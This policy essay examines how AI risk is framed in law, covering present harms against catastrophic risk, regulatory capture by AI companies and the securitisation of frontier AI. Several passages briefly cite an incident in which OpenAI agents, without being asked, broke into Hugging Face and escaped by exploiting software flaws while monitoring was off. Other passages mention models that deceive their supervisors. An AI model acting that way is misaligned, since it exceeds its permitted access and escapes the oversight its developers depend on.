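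Secrecy is easier to defend in biology, where full details of what worked could help an attacker. AISI says in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that it shares its findings on chemical and biological risks directly with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. Yet Active Site asked experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess the risks of publishing, and they approved the release of its trial's design, success rates and statistical methods. AISI and the companies could publish at least that much about their own trials, including the results for participants who worked without a model.

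## What does the frame leave out, and does it draw attention from other harms?

Good evidence that AI helps hackers doesn't show that hacking should take priority over other harms. Some critics say the focus on weapons and cyberattacks neglects harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and lost jobs. Others say it neglects the possibility that people lose control of AI altogether, which worried many early advocates most.

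The first group of critics often treats three separate claims as one: that the frame leaves out present harms, that it makes the public care less about them, and that it diverts staff, money or legislation from them. The first claim is largely true, and the second looks false. The third is true of some institutions but much harder to show for legislation.

### Harms that are already happening

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations sent Rishi Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". The signatories included human rights groups, trade union bodies and academics, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). Their main complaint, quoted by UNI Global Union, was that the summit was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI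 systems". They wrote that, for millions of people, the harms of AI "are felt in the here and now".

The letter also objected to the guest list. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, one of the letter's organisers, said in Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that AI was already affecting who gets hired and fired, but that unions had been "denied proper representation". The signatories were a little unfair to the British officials, whose discussion paper had started with societal harms, but they were right about the agenda, since both of the governments' plans for frontier AI concerned safety.

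Later papers gave examples of the harms critics had in mind. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) cites wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition and companies training models on artists' work without their consent. *AI Safety* (2024) adds racist predictive policing, discriminatory insurance pricing and software that keeps gig workers' wages low. It also argues that such systems may be doing exactly what their owners want. If "safe" means only that a system won't malfunction or help a terrorist, a company can call a discriminatory pricing system safe.

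Part of this narrowness comes from engineering. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes how safety engineers have for decades tried to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. Governments and researchers now want the definition of harm to include the ways AI can reinforce systemic harms such as discrimination. Measuring the harm a biased hiring tool did to someone who never got an interview is much harder than counting the people injured by a faulty brake.

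Other critics object to the word "frontier". Schneier and Sanders (2024) argue in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* that Americans have long used the idea of a frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and that the same could happen with AI. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, calls for rejecting the term altogether. Renaming the models wouldn't change what the laws cover, but the word directs attention to the newest systems, and older facial recognition systems can also lead to wrongful arrests.

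In June 2026 Alondra Nelson, who led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in the Biden White House, criticized American AI policy as a whole for being too narrow. The news aggregator PureSource News quotes her as saying that the White House, OpenAI and Congress were converging on a "narrow vision of AI regulation focused on national security and frontier model safety".

Nelson did not oppose government testing. In an NPR interview published in WHQR's *Trump signs order requesting AI companies submit products for government review* (2026), she called Trump's June order "a move in the right direction". She complained that it relied on companies to volunteer their most dangerous models and that the public would learn nothing about the results, "even at a high level".

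She somewhat overstated the convergence. According to the same PureSource News report, Trump had asked Congress to prioritise child safety in AI legislation. OpenAI had also just published proposals that departed from the White House's approach to safety, as Farrell reports in *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

The criticism that the rules leave out other harms is mostly accurate for the United States, where Trump's order, California's SB 53 and the company frameworks all omit discrimination and job losses. It is less accurate for the EU's code of practice and the UN's scientific panel, which both include discrimination. Environmental harm gets less coverage than most other harms, and even the *International AI Safety Report* gave it no risk section in 2026.

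### The danger many advocates began with

People who fear loss of control have the opposite complaint. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy objected that the new mission covered only harms with "a clear perpetrator". If an AI system running a power grid or a financial market malfunctions, the damage could be devastating even without an attacker. The objection was too harsh on Britain, which kept loss of control on its institute's list, but it fits the US order of June 2026 much better.

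Trump's order, unlike Biden's, leaves out models that evade human control. Axios concluded in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security "rather than broader AI safety concerns". The order doesn't mention CAISI. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI had to take down its recent announcement of new testing agreements with developers while the White House worked on the order.

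The order's hacking benchmark could still help with loss of control. It would probably flag models like those that broke into Hugging Face, because they escaped by exploiting flaws in software. But the benchmark measures what a model can do, not whether it will do it without being asked. Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack the company they attacked. The benchmark would also miss a model that is poor at hacking but good at deceiving the people who supervise it.

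Some of the people most worried about loss of control welcomed the order anyway. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training, praised Trump for treating AI as a technology that could threaten national security and the economy. But he said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". This response resembles Dario Amodei's suggestion in 2023 that governments practise on nearer dangers first. The risk is that governments build skill and institutions for catching hackers, then find these little help with a model that resists its own developer.

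One possible reply is that governments needn't prepare for rogue AI separately, because AI can threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, malice or poor oversight. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Argument from Human Frailty in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. On this view, society already has good reasons to reduce those failings, so it needs to spend little on studying an AI takeover.

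Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which human failings matter most. Defenders of the argument could call every disaster a human failing by tracing the decisions back far enough, but the argument would then be trivially true and give no guidance. The Hugging Face incident supports the case for studying such scenarios, because although leaving the monitoring off was a human failing, OpenAI would have had little reason to build that monitoring if nobody had imagined agents misbehaving.

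A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, argues that the bar for taking a risk seriously should be lower when the possible disaster is bigger. That is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't establish how much of a limited budget that research should get.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code all still cover loss of control. The complaint therefore applies mainly to the US federal government, which dropped loss of control from its definition of a dangerous model weeks before the clearest real case of it.

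### Do warnings of extinction make people care less about other harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, directly tested whether talk of existential risk from AI draws attention from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

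The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group on existential threats from AI, one on its immediate harms and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

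If warnings of extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the group that read nothing. The table shows how much their average ratings differed from that group's. The p-values show how easily chance alone could produce such a difference, and are adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating of immediate harms | First result | Repeat in the third experiment |
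|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% cutoff, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline had any effect. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly missed that cutoff after adjustment and did not reappear in the third experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, people in that experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

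Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), campaigners at organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, found that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They say that campaigns centred on extinction have not kept the public engaged. If so, such campaigns are unlikely to distract people from other harms for long.

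The experiments have limits. They measured the effect of a few headlines, whereas people see such stories over years. The headlines were about existential threats, so the results may not apply to warnings about Chinese hackers or terrorists. Participants could also give every harm a high rating, because they didn't have to choose between them.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post about the study, says the claim that extinction talk distracts from immediate harms "simply is not true". That goes too far, because many of the critics were talking about governments, and a survey of the public can't show how officials set priorities. In Scientific American in 2023, Hanna and Bender argued that AI companies' research misdirects "regulatory attention" to imaginary scenarios. An article in Noema the same year warned that talk of a rogue superintelligence could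 distract regulators and researchers as well as the public. A person can worry about bias and bioweapons at the same time, but a testing team can't spend the same hours on both.

### Staff, money and law

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the political version of the claim. They consider several effects that critics attribute to talk of extinction, including a flood of investment and a preference among politicians for laws about future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention or resources away from present harms.

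Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the seven authors think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. They note that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk. Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of the authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

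The examples in Swoboda and colleagues' paper show that governments can work on extinction risk and harms such as bias at the same time. One example was Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The examples don't show what governments would have done for victims of bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. The effect on funding is even harder to trace. Swoboda and colleagues point out that AI ethics organisations have continued to receive funding, but it might otherwise have grown faster.

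The claim that the frame draws attention from other harms is easier to support for individual institutions. The Bletchley summit had limited seats and two days of discussion, and signatories of the open letter got few of the seats and little of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and privacy when it narrowed its scope to emerging risks. Britain's institute had managed to study both bias and bioweapons, but it stopped focusing on bias because a minister told it to.

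The EU's AI Act advanced both agendas. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, AlgorithmWatch praised its attention to immediate harms and human rights in *AI Safety Summit*, but still saw loopholes. The final version also imposed duties on developers of the most capable models. The European Commission announced that an EU ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

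But the amendment that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and public benefits, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The duties for the most capable models had already started in August 2025. The critics fear this sort of imbalance, although the different dates don't prove that one set of rules displaced the other.

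In the United States, deregulation has been a more obvious threat to rules on present harms than the focus on catastrophic risk. *The mirage of AI deregulation* (Nelson, 2026) describes Trump's plan, announced in December 2025, for a "One Rule" order that would override the states' power to govern AI. Trump said that 50 sets of state rules would destroy American leadership in AI. He didn't argue that states should focus on bioweapons instead. An override could threaten California's law on catastrophic risk as much as state laws on discrimination.

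*When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) gives a smaller example from Canada. In it, a member of the government's AI strategy task force recalls being one of only four people out of thirty who focused on safety, while "everyone else was there to talk growth." If both kinds of critic were among those four, the other 26 people were a bigger obstacle to them than they were to each other.

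### Can other bodies cover the rest?

Defenders of a narrow focus can argue that other harms belong to other regulators, just as an aviation regulator isn't expected to deal with unfair ticket prices. Discrimination law already applies to biased hiring software, whichever model it runs on, and the officials who enforce it know more about employment than experts in frontier risks, such as virologists, do. Anderljung and colleagues took this view in 2023, and California's separate law on companion chatbots is consistent with it.

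This argument is good where another body actually handles the other harms. It is weaker where the first body has something the second lacks, such as the British institute's access to models before release. Someone who suspects that a hiring tool is biased can usually complain only after being turned down for the job.

Arnold and Toner (2024), both at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in *AI regulation's champions can seize common ground—or be swept aside* that the two sides' attacks on each other help companies that oppose any regulation. They propose goals that both sides could support: more technical experts in government, standard ways to measure AI systems, independent audits, a federal system for tracking incidents, and mandatory disclosure for high-stakes models. A good incident-tracking system, for instance, could record both wrongful arrests and escaped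 AI agents.

An essay in Lawfare noted that concerns about labour, race and the environment appeal to the left, while many people who fear catastrophe are closer to libertarians in the technology industry or to national-security hawks. That division probably became harder to bridge when the Trump administration deleted references to diversity and misinformation from federal guidance on AI risk.

Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, doubts that advocates of frontier safety and politicians focused on other AI harms have much reason to cooperate. A politician who cares about jobs or child safety can usually find a bill that addresses only that issue, and most such bills do nothing about frontier risks. Now that CAISI exists and some states require basic transparency, he sees "very little natural convergence" left. Advocates of frontier safety would need their own bargaining power to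 get their ideas into laws written for other purposes.

Leicht is probably right about narrow bills. A rule that makes chatbots check users' ages won't stop a model from hacking its way out of a test. His argument is weaker against the measures Arnold and Toner chose, because an auditor with the right and the expertise to examine a model could look for both bias and deception. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, write from the other camp and say they take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. They want the debate to centre on who is accountable for AI systems, which matters as much to someone wrongly refused a loan as to a company whose servers an AI agent has broken into.

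## Did AI companies shape the agenda in their own interest?

Some critics think governments put weapons, hacking and rogue AI ahead of other harms because it suits the companies that build the models. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, warns that legislators in a hurry to protect the public may write rules that serve the dominant firms, because those firms have the expertise that legislators lack. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

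1. AI companies helped to write the public-safety and national-security frames.
2. The frames benefit those companies.
3. Governments adopted the frames because of the companies' influence.

Even if all three were true, the resulting rules might still be good, because a company can have a selfish motive for warning about a real risk. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, a company that persuades a government to adopt a good rule has not captured it.

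Regulatory capture is hard to establish because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what goals AI regulation should have, the experts named 14, including harm prevention, innovation and legal certainty.

### Who wrote the frame?

Company employees did a good deal of the early writing. Of the 24 people who wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", the 2023 paper that popularised the term "frontier AI", eight listed an affiliation with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere's research lab. A ninth was a contractor for OpenAI at the time. The paper credits three people with significant contributions to both the writing and the research, two of whom worked at OpenAI. Most of the others came from universities and think tanks, and none of them spoke for their employers. Within four months, President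 Biden issued an executive order with a list of dangerous abilities that closely resembled the paper's.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this objection, warning that rules informed by companies' expertise could be biased towards industry. They wanted detailed input from academics and civil society before governments adopted any of the paper's proposals. The guest list at the Bletchley summit suggests that few officials followed this advice.

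Companies' own policies also became models for law. One expert told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. In 2025, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a safety framework. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it pointed out that it and three competitors already published similar material and that the law would hold every covered model to this standard. A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that a large company might want its existing practices to become law because it would spend little more on compliance, while its competitors would have to catch up.

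Money is another connection between AI companies and policymakers. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. The funding gave people who worried about catastrophic risk unusual access to policymaking, but it isn't evidence that the fellows acted on Anthropic's behalf. Companies have also paid for government posts, and that money may make strict regulation less likely. The same former staffer said that adding technical experts to congressional offices sometimes had this effect on the "most extreme" kinds of regulation.

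Many people and groups outside the companies also helped shape the agenda. Non-profits organised both the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training and the statement on extinction. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, works at a university and does not speak for the industry. In October 2026 the news site Transformer quoted his advice: "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies."

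Corporate funding is a poor explanation for why so many academics are worried about AI. Most computer science professors have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which limits their independence. But industries have usually paid for research that plays down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and oil companies did, and *Pitfalls* warns of the same "Deny and Delay Playbook" in AI.

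### What do the companies gain?

In 1971, the economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of capture, that established firms support strict rules because newcomers can't afford to follow them. For example, compliance costs of $5 million a year would equal 0.5% of a large company's $1 billion budget for training models, but 25% of a startup's $20 million budget.

Most frontier laws and proposals avoid creating barriers to entry by exempting startups. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies covered. An economist told Wei and colleagues that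 the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions. Compliance costs matter more for mid-sized companies that are about to cross the thresholds.

The argument that AI companies shaped the agenda in their own interest is stronger for open weights. Developers can't recall or monitor published weights, so a rule requiring them to do either would amount to a ban on publishing. Companies that sell access to closed models would then benefit from losing a free competitor.

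Smaller labs had this worry about the testing framework that the Trump administration finished in August 2026 and kept secret. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, and that it appeared to leave out open-weight models. Leaving them out would spare their developers a review of up to 30 days, but it may also push customers towards closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Nobody outside the process can tell which effect is larger without seeing the rules.

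Warnings about danger may also work as advertising, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers that the model is powerful. When Dario Amodei called on 10 June 2026 for mandatory testing, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call his warnings a marketing ploy or a way to lock in Anthropic's dominance.

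If the companies' warnings were advertising, they have also harmed the companies. The Commerce Department's directive took Anthropic's two best models off the market, and Anthropic itself had publicised the hacking ability that made officials nervous. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite executives' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Marketing can backfire, so this harm doesn't prove the executives were sincere, but it makes a purely commercial explanation less plausible.

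Companies have gained more reliably from framing AI as a national-security issue, particularly as a race with China. The AI Now Institute argues that the idea of a race wins them government support, lets them present calls for accountability as harmful to the national interest, and makes them look too strategically important to fail. The national-security framing has also opened a market for them in defense and security. OpenAI changed its rules in January 2024 to allow military uses, Meta offered its Llama models to US national-security agencies that November, and Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025. OpenAI also argued that letting AI developers train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security.

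*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. One of its examples is a 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

Companies have not benefited equally from this framing. AI Now notes that chip sellers such as Nvidia have lost a huge market because of export controls, and Anthropic spent much of 2026 fighting the Pentagon's blacklist. Still, it is much easier to argue that companies benefit from talk of a race with China than from talk of public safety. A government that fears falling behind has reasons to leave developers alone, but if it fears a catastrophe, it has reasons to test and delay their models.

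### Two opposite accusations

The AI Now Institute has accused AI companies of exploiting fear to avoid binding rules, while David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" in 2025, has accused Anthropic of exploiting fear to bring about such rules.

The AI Now Institute argues that companies asked for regulation when it was popular and vague, then opposed it when it was written into specific bills. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that regulation was "essential". By August 2024, OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 1047. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it was not certain. AI Now also argues that safety work brought officials closer to the industry, because nearly all of it was voluntary and companies helped to set the standards.

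The bill OpenAI opposed could have kept dangerous models off the market, so AI Now understates it by calling it "a minor safety provision". But AI Now is right that OpenAI became much less enthusiastic once a legislature was considering a bill.

Sacks wrote on 14 October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

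Anthropic has supported state laws. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that the company was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. But Anthropic praised the bill partly because it exempted startups, so SB 53 is a poor example of a law that damages startups.

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups have their own reasons to dislike regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations of capture serve their interests, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among others. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among the founders of a super PAC, a political fund that can raise unlimited donations. The super PAC has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly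 policies. A selfish motive wouldn't make either Sacks's accusation or Anthropic's warnings false.

Companies' lobbying on legislation fits AI Now's account better than Sacks's. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, they tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French minister who had been critical of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

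The companies also disagree with one another, which neither accusation really accounts for. In 2026 Anthropic supported AI safety rules in a Massachusetts bill while OpenAI objected to them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. If the industry had stirred up fear in order to get regulated, more companies would probably support the resulting rules.

### Anthropic's draft bill

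The best recent evidence of self-interest involves Anthropic, the company that has asked for regulation most often. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Critics found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and above thresholds like those in SB 53 (50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one.

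In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) adds that the court would owe no deference to the department or to the outside evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

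Both bills require outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft the evaluators would need no licence, and the AI company could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Both bills would override state frontier laws such as SB 53. In June, Anthropic had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

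Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill put the company's June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company would like in law. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic would apparently accept a weak compromise.

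Hashim thinks the draft came from a company seeking protection after a capricious government had targeted it. That motive explains the role of the courts, and wanting protection is reasonable after the June directive. But it doesn't explain the unlicensed evaluators, which would not have prevented the directive and would make things easier for every large developer. Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

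The leak is also evidence against Sacks's theory, because a company that wanted heavy regulation to keep out competitors would be unlikely to have proposed lighter rules than those in the bill already before Congress.

### Did influence decide the matter?

Industry had far more lobbyists than anyone else. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. That year, 77% of the registered meetings that senior European Commission members held on AI were with industry. These figures measure access, not what the lobbyists asked for, but a congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

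Most of what companies say to officials is private, so Wei and colleagues relied on interviews. They held 17 in January and February 2024 with experts from government, research and civil society, mostly in the United States. None of the experts then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The experts named agenda-setting (steering attention towards particular problems and remedies) in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

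One AI ethics researcher complained that companies' focus on text and image generation meant that policing, military and surveillance uses were ignored. This supports the idea that companies narrow the debate. But other interviewees described companies warning officials that regulation would mean losing an "arms race" with China, which is an argument for fewer rules.

Most of the experts didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. The majority worried about capture leading to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it applied. The sample was small, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53, which mostly supported the experts' views.

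*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that people and organisations had sent to US agencies about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, which counts against the fear that companies overwhelm officials with technical information. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. It did not examine what officials did with the comments, and a company that can meet officials privately may not need to write a long one.

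Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for signs of capture and found 249 instances, ranging from lobbying to contentious readings of privacy law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires something else. Companies typically use all three to argue against rules. Birhane and colleagues catalogued tactics and say they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

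Governments also had other reasons to worry, including their own tests of models and, later, real attacks. Executives' proposals don't do especially well in Congress, which has a history of getting stuck on technology policy, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026). In September 2026, a researcher resigning from Anthropic jolted some lawmakers by warning that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

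Company staff helped to frame these risks, and companies have profited from parts of that framing, especially the idea of a race with China. Nobody has shown that governments adopted it because of the companies' influence, or that they would have ignored the dangers otherwise. There is better evidence that companies weakened the laws proposed in response. Much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, Newsom vetoed it, and the state later passed the much weaker SB 53. But Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, and the lobbying may only have reinforced a decision he would have made anyway.

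## What follows when AI policy is run as national security?

When governments treat AI as a matter of national security, officials can act faster and disclose less, and people outside a few agencies and companies have fewer chances to object. International relations scholars have a theory of how this happens, which helps in comparing what Britain and the United States did in 2025 and 2026.

### When is an issue securitised?

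Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitisation theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, something becomes a security issue when somebody, usually a person with authority such as a minister, presents it as a threat to the survival of a state or something else people value, and an audience accepts this. Danger alone isn't enough. Once the audience accepts the threat, leaders can break rules that would normally bind them. If the audience isn't convinced, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue.

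Calling an issue securitised doesn't mean the threat is false, since a government can securitise a real invasion or an imaginary one by the same steps. Buzan and colleagues still generally preferred ordinary politics, because leaders can use talk of threats to silence opponents and escape democratic control.

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel treats Executive Order 14409, the June directive against Anthropic and the renaming of Britain's AI institute as signs that governments are securitising frontier AI. The three cases differ a good deal when judged by securitisation theory's own conditions.

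| | Did a speaker present a threat to survival? | Did an audience accept it? | Did exceptional measures follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK renaming, February 2025 | Yes. Kyle spoke of weapons, cyberattacks and a potentially catastrophic loss of control | Mostly. Even critics accepted the need for security work | No. The institute gained no legal powers |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Partly. Trump treated hacking ability as a national-security matter, but not clearly as a threat to survival | Partly. Some safety advocates welcomed it, while technology executives reportedly objected to an earlier draft | Partly. Developers can decline to take part, but the threshold is classified |
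| Directive of 12 June 2026 | Partly. Officials invoked national security in a letter with few details | Barely. Anthropic obeyed but disagreed | Yes. Officials took two models away from foreign users at once, without publishing evidence |

None of the three clearly meets every condition. The directive comes closest on exceptional measures, but acceptance was weak. Anthropic complied because the letter was binding, and RUSI's commentary mentions a separate letter in which technology and security executives asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" in future.

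The theory fits the directive poorly because an official with broad enough legal powers can act without persuading anyone first. Researchers, ministers and AI companies had also done much of the persuading already. Since 2023, they had described frontier models as possible aids to weapons-making and hacking, and Anthropic had done so more than most.

### Decisions that outsiders can't check

Hurel accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies. But she objects that a small group increasingly decides who may use the models, on terms nobody else can see. She expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

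She uses "fragmentation" to mean that access depends on separate private arrangements. OpenAI and Anthropic each have access tiers for cybersecurity researchers, and some researchers say they don't understand what kind of access they have. Trump's order adds a government tier with a classified threshold. A security firm excluded from one of these tiers may not know which criterion it failed or whom to ask for a review.

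Hurel worries more about the government steering companies than about companies steering the government, which is what "capture" usually means. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with Washington alone. A company that the Pentagon has just blacklisted is in a poor position to refuse a "voluntary" request. Giving the government early access may also help a developer win contracts, so both kinds of capture could happen in the same negotiation.

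RUSI's commentary contrasts this approach with the EU's. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, including by appointing independent experts. These powers are in a published statute, so a company can read what officials may ask for and argue that they have exceeded their authority.

The European system has problems too. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, and Hurel says developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. Developers may give more candid answers to an agency that can't fine them.

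Keeping the hacking benchmark secret is reasonable, but officials could answer most of Hurel's questions without revealing any test. She asks whether a cyber review needs 30 days or whether that was "simply the period that proved negotiable". She also asks whether the government's access covers only the ability it is testing, and whether anyone can revoke that access. Computer-security staff routinely settle such questions before they let a contractor into a network.

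### Allies and poorer countries look elsewhere

The June directive applied to every foreign national, so hospitals in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 as well as hostile governments. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in Évian soon afterwards, but according to RUSI's commentary they did not discuss the directive.

Hurel expects such episodes to push other countries towards their own models or open ones. The European Commission had just announced a technological sovereignty package, and a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned a "fully sovereign" British frontier model. Chile's president had announced Latam-GPT in February. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American customers.

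Most of these projects must have started before June, so the directive can't have caused them, but it did give their supporters a better argument. Companies had already noticed the problem in 2025, when Microsoft promised European customers it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services there.

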